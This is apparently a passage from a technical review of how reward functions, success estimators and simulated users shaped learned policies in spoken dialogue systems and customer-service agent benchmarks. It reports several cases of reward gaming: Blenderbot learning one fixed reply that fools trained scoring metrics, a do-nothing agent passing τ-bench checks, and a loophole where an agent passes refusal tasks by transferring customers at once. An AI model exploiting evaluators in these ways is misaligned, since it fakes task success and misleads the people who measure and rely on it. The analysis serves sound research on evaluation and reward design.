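Two thirds of the calls came from repeat callers, so their gain of 23 points outweighed the beginners' loss of 11. A reward averaged over calls gives more weight to people who call more often. If most people used a tourist line only once, the same policy might make the service worse. The state didn't record whether someone had called before, so the algorithm couldn't learn to treat beginners differently. However, the loss for beginners isn't statistically significant and is based on only about 40 test calls.

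Experience may not be the cause. Everyone did the same six tasks in the same order, so the "expert" calls were also the ones about historic sites in Stanhope, wineries in Lambertville, a theatre near Florham Park and parks in Jersey City. In training, people did much worse on these than on the first two tasks, although practice should have helped. Either the later tasks were harder, or callers couldn't benefit from practice because the system kept changing. Singh and colleagues had warned training callers that NJFun would behave differently from call to call. Test callers used the same policy six times and could get used to it. Some of the 23-point gain might therefore come from consistency, which any fixed policy would have provided.

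A trial could separate these explanations by shuffling the tasks and giving a second group a fixed, hand-written policy. The designers could notice the problem only because they had kept records by task and asked for ratings, none of which entered the reward. Average reward alone would have shown them only a 12-point improvement in completion. Call length was not among the eight measures they compared, so we can't tell from this trial whether a reward without a turn penalty made calls longer, as happened with ELVIS.

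### The music player

Rieser and Lemon had no working system to collect data from, so they ran a wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the system while users believe they are talking to a machine. In German-language sessions, six operators helped 21 people choose music during a simulated drive. The operators could read out the matching songs or show them on a screen, and they often showed too many. One displayed 142 versions of "Layla". Users complained that long lists distracted them from driving, but they also disliked long dialogues.

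The system therefore had to learn when to stop asking questions and present what it had found, and whether to do so by voice or on the screen. PARADISE-style regression gave the reward:

reward = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

The target was task ease, the average of two answers about whether the task was easy and the information easy to find. Walker had used the sum of all nine answers. Both choices are defensible, but they give different rewards. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) describes turning a questionnaire into a single number as still a problem, and adds that questionnaires are usually not feasible in real use.

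The three terms fit the data poorly, explaining only 14% of the variance in task ease, compared with 39% for ELVIS. To score presentations that no one had rated, Rieser and Lemon also fitted curves that predicted users' opinions of a presentation from the number of songs in it. The curve for the screen was a parabola that peaked at about 15 songs, while the one for speech was a straight line that became negative at four songs.

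From simulated dialogues, the policy learned to keep asking questions until the list of matching songs was short enough, and then to present it immediately. In one test dialogue, a user asks for some blues, which matches 175 songs. The system asks for an artist, the user names an album instead, and the system shows the ten remaining songs. The user clicks on one, and the system plays it.

For comparison, Rieser and Lemon built a policy that imitated the average operator. It presented fewer than four matches by speech and any larger number on the screen. They could find no pattern in when operators presented results, so the policy presented them in 48% of cases, as the operators had. In another test dialogue, it responds to a request for blues by displaying all 175 songs, which the user ignores. Later, with 13 matches left, it asks for a song title instead of showing the list, and the user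 has to ask what there is.

Seventeen people used both systems, so this comparison is better controlled than the other two. They typed their requests, and the tasks were in English.

| Measure | Imitation of operators | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Songs shown on screen | 52 | 9 |
| Average reward | −628.2 | 37.6 |
| Task ease (up to 7) | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing of presentation | 4.42 | 5.36 |
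| Screen presentation | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Would use it in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |

All of these differences are significant. Rieser and Lemon summarise them as almost 18 times more reward and ratings about 10% higher. (They also mention a 49% improvement in task ease, but the averages in the table differ by 15%.)

The figure of 18 is the 666-point gap between the two rewards divided by the learned policy's reward of 37.6. Such a ratio has no clear meaning when one reward is negative. Adding 1,000 points to every dialogue's reward would not change the policies' ranking or the callers' experience, but the learned policy's reward would be only 2.8 times the other policy's.

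The 666-point gap in reward is still far too large for the ratings. The reward is 100 times the regression's prediction of task ease, with the constant left out, so the gap predicts a difference of almost 7 points in task ease. The original ratings used a five-point scale, and the observed difference was 0.73 on a seven-point scale.

The extra turns account for only about 16 of the 666 points, and users completed nearly all tasks with both systems, so almost all of the gap comes from the parabola for lists on the screen. A parabola gets steeper away from its peak and has no lower limit, while a rating can't go below the bottom of its scale. The user who had seen 142 versions of "Layla" gave the screen presentation a 1, the lowest rating. Judging by the published examples, that list would score about −470 on the curve. The dialogue with the list of 175 songs received a total reward of −6,577,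 and the user rated task ease at 2 out of 7.

The exaggeration probably distorted the score more than the policy. On the same curve, a list of about 24 songs loses as many points as an extra turn, so the system can gain by asking another question well before the penalties become absurd. For a list of 175, a penalty of 50 points would usually lead to the same decision as one of 6,500. The exaggeration would matter in a system that had to weigh a long list against something else, such as failing to find the song at all, because almost any failure would score better than a long list.

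Users preferred the learned policy, which is the clearest success of the three trials. But the imitation policy was a weak baseline because it didn't limit list length or account for timing. A designer who had read the complaints from the first study could have written "show at most 15 songs" by hand, and Rieser and Lemon didn't test such a rule. Women clearly favoured the learned policy, while men were more indifferent. Performance on the simulated driving task didn't differ significantly between the policies, although distraction had been a main complaint about long lists.

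Rieser and Lemon had users type so that speech recognition errors, which strongly affect ratings, would not obscure the effect of the lists. However, they had trained the policy on the assumption that the system misunderstands 30% of utterances, so it often confirmed requests that users had typed clearly. The trial therefore supports the reward's treatment of lists, but provides little evidence on whether the reward balances confirmations against turns correctly.

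### Would another reward have produced another policy?

None of the three groups used real callers to test policies learned from two different rewards. The closest evidence comes from ELVIS, where researchers fitted several functions as the data grew. *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, by Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, used the 108 calls in which only initiative varied. Fromer used those calls and 124 more.

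| Fitted function | Initiative | Reading | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues: 0.21 completion + 0.47 recognition − 0.15 time | system | read the first message | short |
| Fromer: 0.25 completion + 0.54 recognition − 0.34 time + 0.26 system turns + 0.20 rejections − 0.10 interruptions | system | only list the messages | short |
| Walker: 0.27 completion + 0.54 recognition − 0.09 interruptions + 0.15 rejections | system | read the first message | full at first, then short |

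System initiative scores best under all of these weights, even when the reward penalises time, because its advantage in recognition outweighs the longer calls. Fromer's function also gives credit for system turns while penalising time, which makes some sense because more turns in the same time means shorter turns.

The two 1998 studies found different best ways of reading messages, although both learned from the same 124 calls. In Fromer's results, the values were close (0.224 for listing and 0.209 for reading the first message, once the caller had completed one task), and some had not settled. When values are this close, the choice depends on details of the regression that can hardly be determined from the data.

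Fromer also tried giving a reward in every state instead of only at the end. The full summary then became the best type of summary at every stage of the call. For reading, the best strategy early in the call was to start with the first message, and later it was to list the messages and tell the caller what to say. Fromer considers these results more reliable because the estimates settled sooner. But rewards given in every state add up, so the total depends on how many states a call passes through as well as on how well it goes. An algorithm can also settle quickly on the best policy for the wrong reward, and the policy learned from this reward was never tested with callers.

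ELVIS might have learned nothing from a reward for task completion alone. Walker notes that callers could finish the tasks with any version, so that reward would have shown no difference between the strategies. NJFun's callers failed about half the time, so the same kind of reward could show differences there. When Singh and colleagues calculated the best policy for their partial-credit score, it was almost the same as the best policy for exact completion.

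Rieser and Lemon checked their reward against the ratings from their own test. They repeated the regression for each of the two systems, and the new functions explained about half of the variance, compared with 14% for the original. The coefficients kept their signs. The two new functions agreed closely with each other but much less well with the original. One point of presentation score was worth about one and a half turns in the new functions, up from a little under half a turn. Task completion dropped out of the new functions because almost everyone now completed the tasks.

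Rieser and Lemon conclude that the first study gave a valid first estimate of what users wanted, citing its function's typical error of only 0.82 on the five-point scale. But a function that explains so little of the variance is only slightly more accurate than predicting the average rating for everyone. Rieser and Lemon leave retraining the system, as better estimates of users' preferences become available, to future work.

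## Who decides that a dialogue succeeded?

The usual reward gives 20 points for success, but the system can't observe over the telephone whether callers got what they wanted. NJFun's designers compared the system's slots with the task they had given the caller. ELVIS's reward used whether the caller believed the task was done.

Objective success means that the system supplied everything in a task assigned beforehand. Reported success is the caller's answer when asked whether the dialogue succeeded. Estimated success is the output of a model that is given the dialogue but not the task. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) describes a call on which these measures differ. A paid caller was supposed to get a phone number, among other things, but forgot to ask for it. The objective check marked the call as failed, while the caller reported a success.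 A model that estimates whether the system supplied everything the caller asked for should also count it as a success. The objective check is misleading here because the system did nothing wrong. Callers' reports can also mislead, for example when a caller happily accepts the wrong restaurant.

Only simulated users and paid callers have assigned tasks, so a system that learns from the public can't use objective success. Asking callers whether the dialogue succeeded also has problems. Su and colleagues note that real callers often hang up once they have their answer, or say yes out of politeness, and that paid callers worry that a bad rating will affect their pay.

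### Learning from callers' reports

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues tested a reward based on users' own reports of success in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011). Over 24 days, 252 paid participants held 2,960 conversations with a system that recommended restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. After each call, they pressed 1 if they believed they had completed their task and 0 if not. The system received the usual reward, with a 1 counting as success.

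The policy was random at first. In one early call, someone asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system gave the pub's phone number. It later said that the caller was looking for a French restaurant. But the learning algorithm generalised between similar belief states, so it needed far fewer than the 100,000 dialogues that Young and colleagues thought realistic systems required. After 680 dialogues, callers reported success about as often as with a policy trained on a simulated user.

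The researchers then let the system continue learning. Reported and objective success rose and fell together until about the 1,500th dialogue, then diverged. Overall, callers reported far more successes than the objective check found:

| Policy | Dialogues | Reported success | Objective success | Reported success if task complete | Reported success if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% | 80% | 26% |
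| Learned from callers | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on simulated user | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 94% | 68% |

Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily recognise failure when a system behaves irrationally, but tend to report success once it behaves sensibly. Alternatively, better policies may fail in smaller ways. A call fails the objective check if a postcode is missing, which the caller may not notice or care about.

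Whatever the reason, these rates change the trade-off between success and length. For the policy learned from callers, a complete task earned the 20 points 94% of the time and an incomplete one 57% of the time, so completing the task added only 7.4 points on average. With a turn penalty of 1, an extra question is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of completion by about 14 percentage points, instead of the 5 that would be enough if only complete tasks earned the reward. At the rates for the policy trained on the simulated user, the difference is 5.2 points and the threshold is 19. The system gains less from avoiding failures when callers overlook more of them, even though the designer's reward for success is still 20.

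Gašić and colleagues point out that, in theory, a learner with unlimited data needs only the expected reward to be right. Errors that average out to zero would therefore not matter. Callers' errors mostly favoured the system, so they would not have averaged out over more calls.

In a simulation, giving an inaccurate reward 30% of the time did much more damage than misunderstanding up to half of what users said. The researchers also trained two policies from recorded calls, one on 1,952 dialogues and the other on the 1,362 in which the caller's report matched the objective check. The second policy did better with simulated users despite having 30% less data.

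The Cambridge group therefore began to discard dialogues on which the two measures disagreed. This wastes data and distorts what remains. At the rates in the table for the policy learned from callers, the filter keeps 94% of complete dialogues but only 43% of incomplete ones, so the system would learn from a set in which 72% of dialogues are complete, when the real figure is 54%. The filter also needs an assigned task, so it cannot be used for dialogues with the public.

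### Estimating success without knowing the task

*Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) replaced both measures with a neural network that estimated whether a finished dialogue had succeeded. At every turn, the network received the most likely interpretation of the user's words, the belief state, the system's action and the turn number. The researchers trained it on simulated dialogues, where they knew each user's goal. Simulated users ask for everything in their goals, so the network should learn to detect whether the system supplied what the user requested, which is also what matters with real callers.

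Trained on 18,000 dialogues, the network labelled over 93% of new simulated dialogues correctly. The researchers then used it to supply the success reward for live training with paid callers. They trained comparison policies only on calls where the caller's report matched the objective check. These needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones, while policies trained with the network could use every call.

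In a further 600 calls without learning, callers reported success in 89.5% of dialogues with the network-trained policies and 84.9% with the others. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the sensible conclusion is that the network did no harm. The researchers left objective success out of this test because paid callers often didn't follow their instructions, so the test doesn't show how many tasks the system completed.

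The network also depended on the system's understanding of the call. If the recogniser mistook "north" for "south" with high confidence and the caller never objected, the belief state would look the same as in a successful call. Su and colleagues later found that simulated failures were also unlike real ones, since most ran to the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers gave up at many different points. A network trained on the simulations could learn that long calls fail, and then fail to detect the failure when a real caller hangs up in annoyance after four turns.

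In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) learned the estimator from callers during the trial. One neural network compressed each dialogue into 64 numbers. A Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that the group also used for policies, compared the result with dialogues that callers had already rated. It produced a probability of success and allowed for some ratings being wrong. If the probability was between 15% and 85%, the system asked the caller and added the answer to its data. Otherwise it trusted the estimate. (It asked more freely during the first 50 calls.)

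They compared four sources for the success reward, training three policies with each:

| Source of the success reward | Reported success, dialogues 400–500 | Reported success, dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's report, if the objective check agrees | 85.0% | not continued |
| Network trained on simulated dialogues | 89.0% | not continued |
| Caller's report | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process, asking when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

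The last three don't differ significantly in the first period, but in the second, the system trained with the Gaussian process did significantly better than the one trained on callers' reports. This is a little surprising, since the second system was learning directly from the ratings used to compare them. Su and colleagues credit the Gaussian process's allowance for wrong ratings. All these figures are reported successes, which may overstate how many tasks were completed. In the 2011 trial, a policy with 85.7% reported success completed only 63.7% of its tasks.

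With the Gaussian process, the system asked callers to rate only 454 of 2,550 dialogues. The researchers compared the model's estimates for the other 2,096 with what callers thought. The estimates were right 95% of the time, but callers counted 90% of these dialogues as successes, so always predicting success would have been nearly as accurate. The model recognised only 52% of the 204 failures, and the other 98 or so received the full 20 points.

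Those mistakes are hard to correct with this method, because the system asks callers only when the model is uncertain. The model gave each of those failed calls at least an 85% probability of success, so the system never asked about them and the callers' answers never entered its data. Occasionally asking about calls that the model rated as near certain could have revealed some of these mistakes.

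### Rewarding the quality of the conversation

Experts can rate recorded calls, which avoids bothering callers. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, took experts' scores for whole dialogues with a system that booked landline repairs, and worked out rewards for the individual steps. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues used expert ratings to replace task success altogether in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017). Their reward was

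reward = 5 × (quality − 1) − turns

where quality runs from 1 to 5. An estimator supplied the quality score. The researchers had trained it on 200 calls to a Pittsburgh bus information line, in which three experts had rated every turn. It used 16 measures of how the call was going, such as recognition confidence and whether the system had just repeated a question. None of them depended on what the caller wanted, so the same estimator could be used for restaurants or laptops.

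Two live calls show how much this changes the reward. In the first, which used a policy trained on task success, the system repeated its welcome message and then asked about price three times, although the caller had said "expensive" at the start. The system eventually recommended a restaurant and the call counted as a success, but its estimated quality was 1. In the second, which used a policy trained on quality, the system recommended a restaurant after less trouble, and the estimated quality was 4. The calls took seven and six turns, and they score 13 and 14 under the usual reward but −7 and 9 under the quality reward.

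In simulation, the quality reward usually made dialogues shorter, with mixed effects on success. These are the results when the simulated recogniser made errors 15% of the time:

| Task | Success, success reward | Success, quality reward | Turns, success reward | Turns, quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 86% | 85% | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Cambridge hotels | 79% | 66% | 7.3 | 6.5 |
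| San Francisco restaurants | 58% | 65% | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| San Francisco hotels | 71% | 67% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Laptops | 59% | 63% | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Televisions | 85% | 78% | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The only significant differences in success are the losses for Cambridge hotels and televisions. For laptops, the policy trained on quality reaches about 5.9 on the usual reward, compared with 2.8 for the policy trained on that reward. As in the group's experiments with success weights, the baseline was still far from fully trained after 1,000 dialogues.

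Estimated quality rose in every setting, but this is weak evidence because the same estimator supplied the reward. In the live trial, which is better evidence, the quality reward produced about the same success rate as the success reward, and the callers themselves reported slightly higher satisfaction.

Ultes (2020) later found that the original estimator was less accurate than it had seemed, because parts of the same call had appeared in both its training and test data. When whole calls were kept apart, it was within one point of the experts' rating 86% of the time, compared with 94% for a new estimator. Under this formula one point of quality is worth five turns, enough to change whether the system asks another question, although Ultes treats a one-point error as having little effect on the reward. Policies trained in simulation with the new estimator still succeeded about as often as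 those trained on success itself (91% against 92% at the 15% error rate), and took 6.5 turns instead of 7.1.

None of the estimator's inputs measured whether the caller had received the right answer, so a system could in principle score well with short, smooth and useless calls. The success rates show that these policies didn't do that, but the estimator did miss a smaller problem in the better of the two live calls. The system asked the caller to confirm "international" food, moved on to the price, and then asked for the same confirmation again. The estimator missed this because it checked for repeats only against the previous turn.

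Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, instead used an estimator that took the words of the dialogue as input, trained on 400 calls from the same bus line. In simulated bus enquiries with six constraints, task success was 97% with the estimator as the reward and 81% with a reward for success. On Cambridge restaurants, a task outside the estimator's training data, success was 44% with the estimator and 99% with the success reward. Results varied widely across the three restaurant training runs, but the estimator was clearly no longer a useful reward.

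### One reply for every conversation

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) looked for replies that would fool an estimator in open-ended chat, where there is no task to complete. Other researchers had trained models to score a reply given the conversation so far, and several of these models' scores correlated well with people's judgments. Deriu and colleagues used each model's score as the reward for Blenderbot, a chatbot that could already hold a reasonable conversation.

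Researchers tested six scoring models on three collections of conversations, ran each experiment ten times, and examined the highest-scoring run. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, the chatbot ended up giving the same reply to everything. In the others, it copied what the person had said or put words from the conversation into a fixed template.

Deriu and colleagues found that all the scoring models they tested failed to detect some obviously bad replies. A model called MAUDE scored one fixed reply across a set of everyday conversations. The reply wished the other person luck and asked "What kind of car did you get?" It averaged 0.985 out of 1, while replies written by people averaged 0.898. Another model gave 0.435 to a string of exclamation marks, asterisks and mild swearing, and 0.0006 to human replies. Not every trick reply scored higher than the human ones.

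With a badly weighted formula, the designer would look for the fault in a different place. In the date example, anyone could see why hanging up was the best policy by adding up the terms of the formula, and could fix it by changing one number. MAUDE has no number that sets the value of asking about cars. Its scores may be reasonable for the kind of replies people write, and testing it on more of those would not reveal the problem. The learning algorithm finds it by trying replies that nobody had thought to test.

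Changing the reward weights doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the success estimator's errors. If a system earns 20 points for estimated success, raising the reward to 47 increases the gain from fooling the estimator. The designer has to collect judgments of the new behaviour and retrain the estimator, after which the policy may learn to exploit another error. The satisfaction functions fitted by PARADISE had the same problem outside the data they were fitted to, but they had only two or three terms, so a designer could see why hanging up scored well.

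The Cambridge systems never failed as dramatically as Blenderbot, probably because their output was more limited. They chose among about 20 kinds of action and took their wording from templates, while Blenderbot could write anything.

### Checking the database

Customer-service agents built on large language models can also write anything, and they can change bookings and orders. Researchers often test them on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers, where success is again measured objectively. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes if the final database matches the answer key exactly and a text search finds any required information in the agent's messages. *MUA-RL* (2025) and *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) train agents with reinforcement learning and evaluate them on τ-bench or its successor, τ²-bench.

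*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises the database check for giving unambiguous criteria and removing subjectivity. The check is consistent, but its verdict can be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, but ignoring the customer also passes the check because both responses leave the database unchanged.

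Some capable models of the time scored lower than that. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 30% on 50 airline tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 at 54%. Under the usual reward, with this check deciding success, an agent that hung up in the first turn would average 6.6 on the airline tasks. If success were measured correctly, it would score −1. The fault lies in the definition of success rather than in the reward's weights.

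In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in all 165 tasks, talking to an agent based on GPT-5.2. They judged 67% of the dialogues that passed the benchmark's check successful, and the other 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Of the dialogues that failed the check, they judged 70.6% successful, so failing dialogues were, if anything, slightly more likely to satisfy the customer.

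Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes in the answer keys. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes using two language models to sort failed airline runs into agents' errors and benchmark errors. *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that the latest τ²-bench release contains more than 75 corrections to airline and retail tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the older version. In some of the dialogues that passed but left customers dissatisfied, the agent may have correctly refused a request. Customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that says it has cancelled an order when it hasn't. The two measures differ widely, but the figures don't show how often each was right.

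A language model can also act as the judge. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations that people rated. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 1.11 points on average, about 55% of the scale, and was also too generous about whether customers would use the agent again. On task completion it was stricter than people by only 0.15 points on average, but a small average difference can hide many errors in both directions. Across all the questions, its ratings were typically off by about 28% of the scale.

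Judging a dialogue is easier when the judge is given the expected outcome, but the judge's instructions can create new loopholes. The judge in *UniACE* (2026) receives the expected outcomes and the conversation, and returns 1 or 0. Its instructions count a transfer to a human representative as a refusal. This is reasonable for an agent that has checked the rules and can't help. But if a developer used the same judge as a reward, an agent could pass every task that calls for a refusal by transferring the customer immediately.

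Refusals are hard to score because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent did its job. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) identifies them as the tasks on which scoring by outcome and scoring by behaviour give different results. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines what the agent did separately from what it told the customer about the rules, so that procedural errors are visible even when the database is correct. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports both the database check and the share of expected actions that the agent carried out. An agent that ignores the customer would fail the second measure on any task whose expected actions include looking up the ticket.

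## Did policies learn to suit the simulated user instead of real callers?

Even a reward that scores every dialogue correctly can produce a bad policy if the training dialogues are unlike real ones. In the equation for the value of an action, the designer supplies the reward R, but the probabilities P of what happens next depend on the user in the training dialogues. Most designers used a simulated user, so their algorithms searched for the policy that worked best with the simulator.

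### How a simulated user works

Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, describe training in two phases. A user model first learns from recorded dialogues how people reply, and the dialogue manager is then trained by interacting with that model. They say the model's replies should vary as much as a real population's, but within one dialogue should match a single caller's goal, expertise and patience. The model must also be simple enough to train on a limited number of recordings.

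The simplest user model, the bigram model, bases each reply only on the system's last act. If 60 of 100 recorded questions about the date drew a date and 10 drew silence, the simulated user gives a date 60% of the time and says nothing 10% of the time. It has no goal, so it can ask for London in one turn and Paris in the next. Levin and colleagues' model for flight enquiries allows only conventional question-and-reply pairs. It has one probability for answering the question and others for volunteering extra slots, but still no goal. Scheffler and Young added an explicit goal, a list of slots and values, with rules that keep the replies consistent with it. Pietquin combined such a goal with Levin's probabilities and a simple record of the user's memory and satisfaction.

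Later Cambridge simulators also kept an agenda, a stack of things the user still has to say. A simulated user who wants a cheap Chinese restaurant starts with both requirements on the stack. If the system mishears "Chinese" as "Japanese", the simulator adds a correction to the top of the stack, and the user says it next.

A separate program usually generates recognition errors. In *Evaluation of a hierarchical reinforcement learning spoken dialogue system* (2010), Cuayáhuitl, Renals and colleagues inserted, deleted or substituted slot values with a probability of 20%. They also distorted 10% of the values in the system's utterances, because people mishear too.

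### A caller who never hangs up

As an invented example, suppose a system has one slot left to fill. It can repeat its question, which takes one turn and works 30% of the time, or read out a menu, which takes four turns and always works. The reward is the usual 20 for success and −1 per turn. The simulated user keeps answering however many times the system repeats the question, while 20% of real callers hang up after each failed attempt.

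| Policy | Score with simulated callers | Score with real callers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question until it works | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| Read out the menu | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The algorithm learns to repeat the question, but about a third of real callers hang up before the repetition works. In a test with the same simulated user, every call would succeed.

Changing the reward weights can't correct this. Both policies always succeed in simulation, so a larger success reward favours neither. Repeating takes 3.3 turns on average and the menu takes four, so a larger turn penalty favours repeating even more. The designer has to change the simulator. If even 2% of simulated callers hung up after each failed attempt, the menu would score higher.

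### Three simulated users, one reward

In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed only the simulated user. They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models to 697 recorded dialogues from Communicator, a project in which 97 people booked flights, hotels and cars with four hand-written systems. The models learned from the recogniser's output instead of what people had said, so their replies already included recognition errors.

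The task was to book a one-way flight with four slots: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot was unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 81 states. In one turn, the system could request some slots and confirm others, explicitly or implicitly. Hand-written rules stopped it from confirming an unknown slot or requesting a known one. The reward was −1 per system action and 20 once all four slots were filled and confirmed, with a discount factor of 0.9. The researchers trained one policy with each simulated user for 100,000 dialogues, and found that training for a million made no difference.

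The test reward function gave 25 points for each filled slot and another 25 for each confirmed one, and subtracted 1 per system action. All three policies beat every hand-written system when tested on the simulated user they had each trained with. Even the policy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best Communicator system. Testing on the training simulator was the standard method at the time, so most researchers would have done no further tests.

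Schatzmann and colleagues then swapped the simulated users. The policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin models still did well on the bigram model, where all three policies scored about the same. On the Pietquin model, the bigram-trained policy fell to 62.9, well below the good hand-written systems. The standard error was so large (14.3 over 100 dialogues) that some of these dialogues must have run past 80 system actions.

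The researchers found the cause by reading the policy. In many states, the bigram-trained system confirmed a value implicitly without asking a question, as if it said "A flight to London" and waited. The recordings included turns where the system combined an implicit confirmation with a question and the user replied. The bigram model couldn't learn that the confirmation alone might draw no reply, so its simulated user kept answering. The simulated users in the other two models rarely reply to an implicit confirmation, especially when the value is right. With them, the system could keep confirming the same value to a silent user.

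This fault lay in the simulator. The reward, states and actions were the same for all three policies, and a simulator fault explains both the good score on one model and the bad score on another. A test on the bigram model could not have revealed the fault, because that model produces the same unlikely replies in testing as in training.

All three policies opened by requesting all four slots at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the unknown slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the Communicator systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expect that real people would respond badly to so many requests at once, that recognition would suffer, and that more callers would hang up. None of the three simulators accounted for these effects, so swapping one for another could not reveal the problem. The simulators are again the likely cause, but the evidence is weaker because nobody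 tested the policies on people.

The paper also checked the policies without a simulator, by measuring how closely each recorded Communicator dialogue followed a learned policy and whether the closer ones scored better. They scored slightly better, with correlations of 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained policy, 0.21 for the Levin-trained one and 0.16 for the bigram-trained one. The paper calls the last figure insignificant because it is below 0.195, but that threshold suits a sample of about 100, and there were 643 dialogues, so all three correlations are probably real, though weak. The method also can't be used to judge an opening that requests four slots at once, since the recorded systems asked for far fewer.

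### Fully learned and partly hand-written policies

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues tested their policies on people. Their 26-slot system booked flights, hotels and cars. They had no recordings to learn from, so they wrote the simulated user as a few rules. It answered requests, accepted correct confirmations, repeated itself after an apology or an incorrect confirmation, and otherwise stayed silent. It also accepted some incorrect confirmations.

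They compared three policies. One was entirely hand-written. For the fully learned policy, the algorithm could choose any action available in the current part of the task. For the partly hand-written one, flow charts fixed the obvious moves and left the algorithm to choose where several seemed reasonable. The charts also stopped the system from apologising for not understanding a value when its confidence was medium or high. Both learned policies had the same reward, which favoured short dialogues. The system lost 1 point for most actions and 10 for certain mistakes, such as greeting the user twice. Thirty-two people each made six bookings, two with each policy.

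| Measure | Hand-written | Fully learned | Partly hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| System turns | 16.6 | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Seconds | 177 | 140 | 165 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.1 | 26.6 | 28.7 |

The fully learned policy was the fastest only because the experimenters cut some of its dialogues short. It sometimes got stuck in a loop, and they ended the dialogue once it had repeated an action three times. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Cuayáhuitl, 2009), the thesis behind the study, gives an example in which a user wants a flight from Edinburgh to London on December 6th. The system gets the date right at first, but then mishears the user's cut-off answer about the airline as "May 8th". It later searches for a flight, then repeats "Please wait while I retrieve information" until someone stops it.

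The loops had already appeared in simulation, where an earlier version apologised endlessly. They weren't visible during training because the system took a random action 1% of the time, which eventually broke any loop. Without the random actions, the system couldn't leave a loop. Cuayáhuitl added a penalty of 10 for any action that left the state unchanged. The policy that people tested already included this penalty, which made the loops rarer but didn't end them.

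Cuayáhuitl suggests that incoherent behaviour can arise when the reward doesn't penalise bad actions properly, but that seems unlikely to explain the database loop. The stated reward deducted 10 points for every repetition, so a policy that looped forever would lose points without limit and could not be the best one for that reward. Missing state information wasn't the cause either, because the state recorded that the search had found nothing.

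The learned policy may have kept searching despite the penalty because the simulated database drew each result at random. In the thesis's simulations, the hand-written policy made about 4.47 searches per dialogue and invited the user to change a requirement 0.47 times, so each invitation led to one more search. The learned policy made nearly as many searches (about 4.43) but only 0.04 to 0.13 invitations, even though the hand-written rules took over in this test whenever a learned action changed nothing. It seems to have repeated failed searches unchanged and usually found something on the second attempt. If results were random, searching again would be quicker than asking the user to change a requirement, but a real database returns the same empty result every time. Cuayáhuitl doesn't offer this explanation, and averages can't prove it.

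The simulated recogniser was also unrealistic. It got 20% of keywords wrong, compared with 29% in the trial, and it assigned confidence levels at random, so in training they were unrelated to whether a value was right. With real users, the fully learned policy accepted a wrong value without checking in 12% of its decisions about recognised values, compared with 9% for the partly hand-written policy and 3% for the hand-written one. The simulator may be responsible, but so may the reward, which had no penalty for a wrong value, and the two causes can't be separated using the trial.

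The partly hand-written policy did well despite this crude simulation, probably because its rules excluded many of the actions that were simulated poorly. It completed as many tasks as the hand-written policy in 9% fewer turns, although user satisfaction did not differ significantly. Training on a simulated user does not always make a policy worse with real callers. The Cambridge policy trained this way completed more tasks with paid callers than the one trained directly on such callers.

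### When the state hides the problem

*Using Dialogue Acts in dialogue strategy learning* (Frampton, 2008) studied what a system should do when it fails to understand a reply, both in simulation and with real users. The simulated users were n-gram models, in which a reply depends on the previous three or four turns. The reward was 100 for searching the database with all three slots confirmed, −75 for any other search, −100 if the user hung up, −50 for a transfer to a person and −5 per turn.

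One policy's state recorded only whether each slot was empty, filled or confirmed. If the system asked for the first slot and didn't understand the answer, the state usually stayed the same, so the system asked again. It repeated itself in 91% of the states where progress had stalled. Another policy's state also recorded the last system and user actions, and this system repeated itself in 54% of such states. Otherwise it mostly moved on to another slot and sometimes went back to an earlier one. It usually moved on after a reply that made no sense for the task, but repeated the question when the recogniser had picked up nothing usable.

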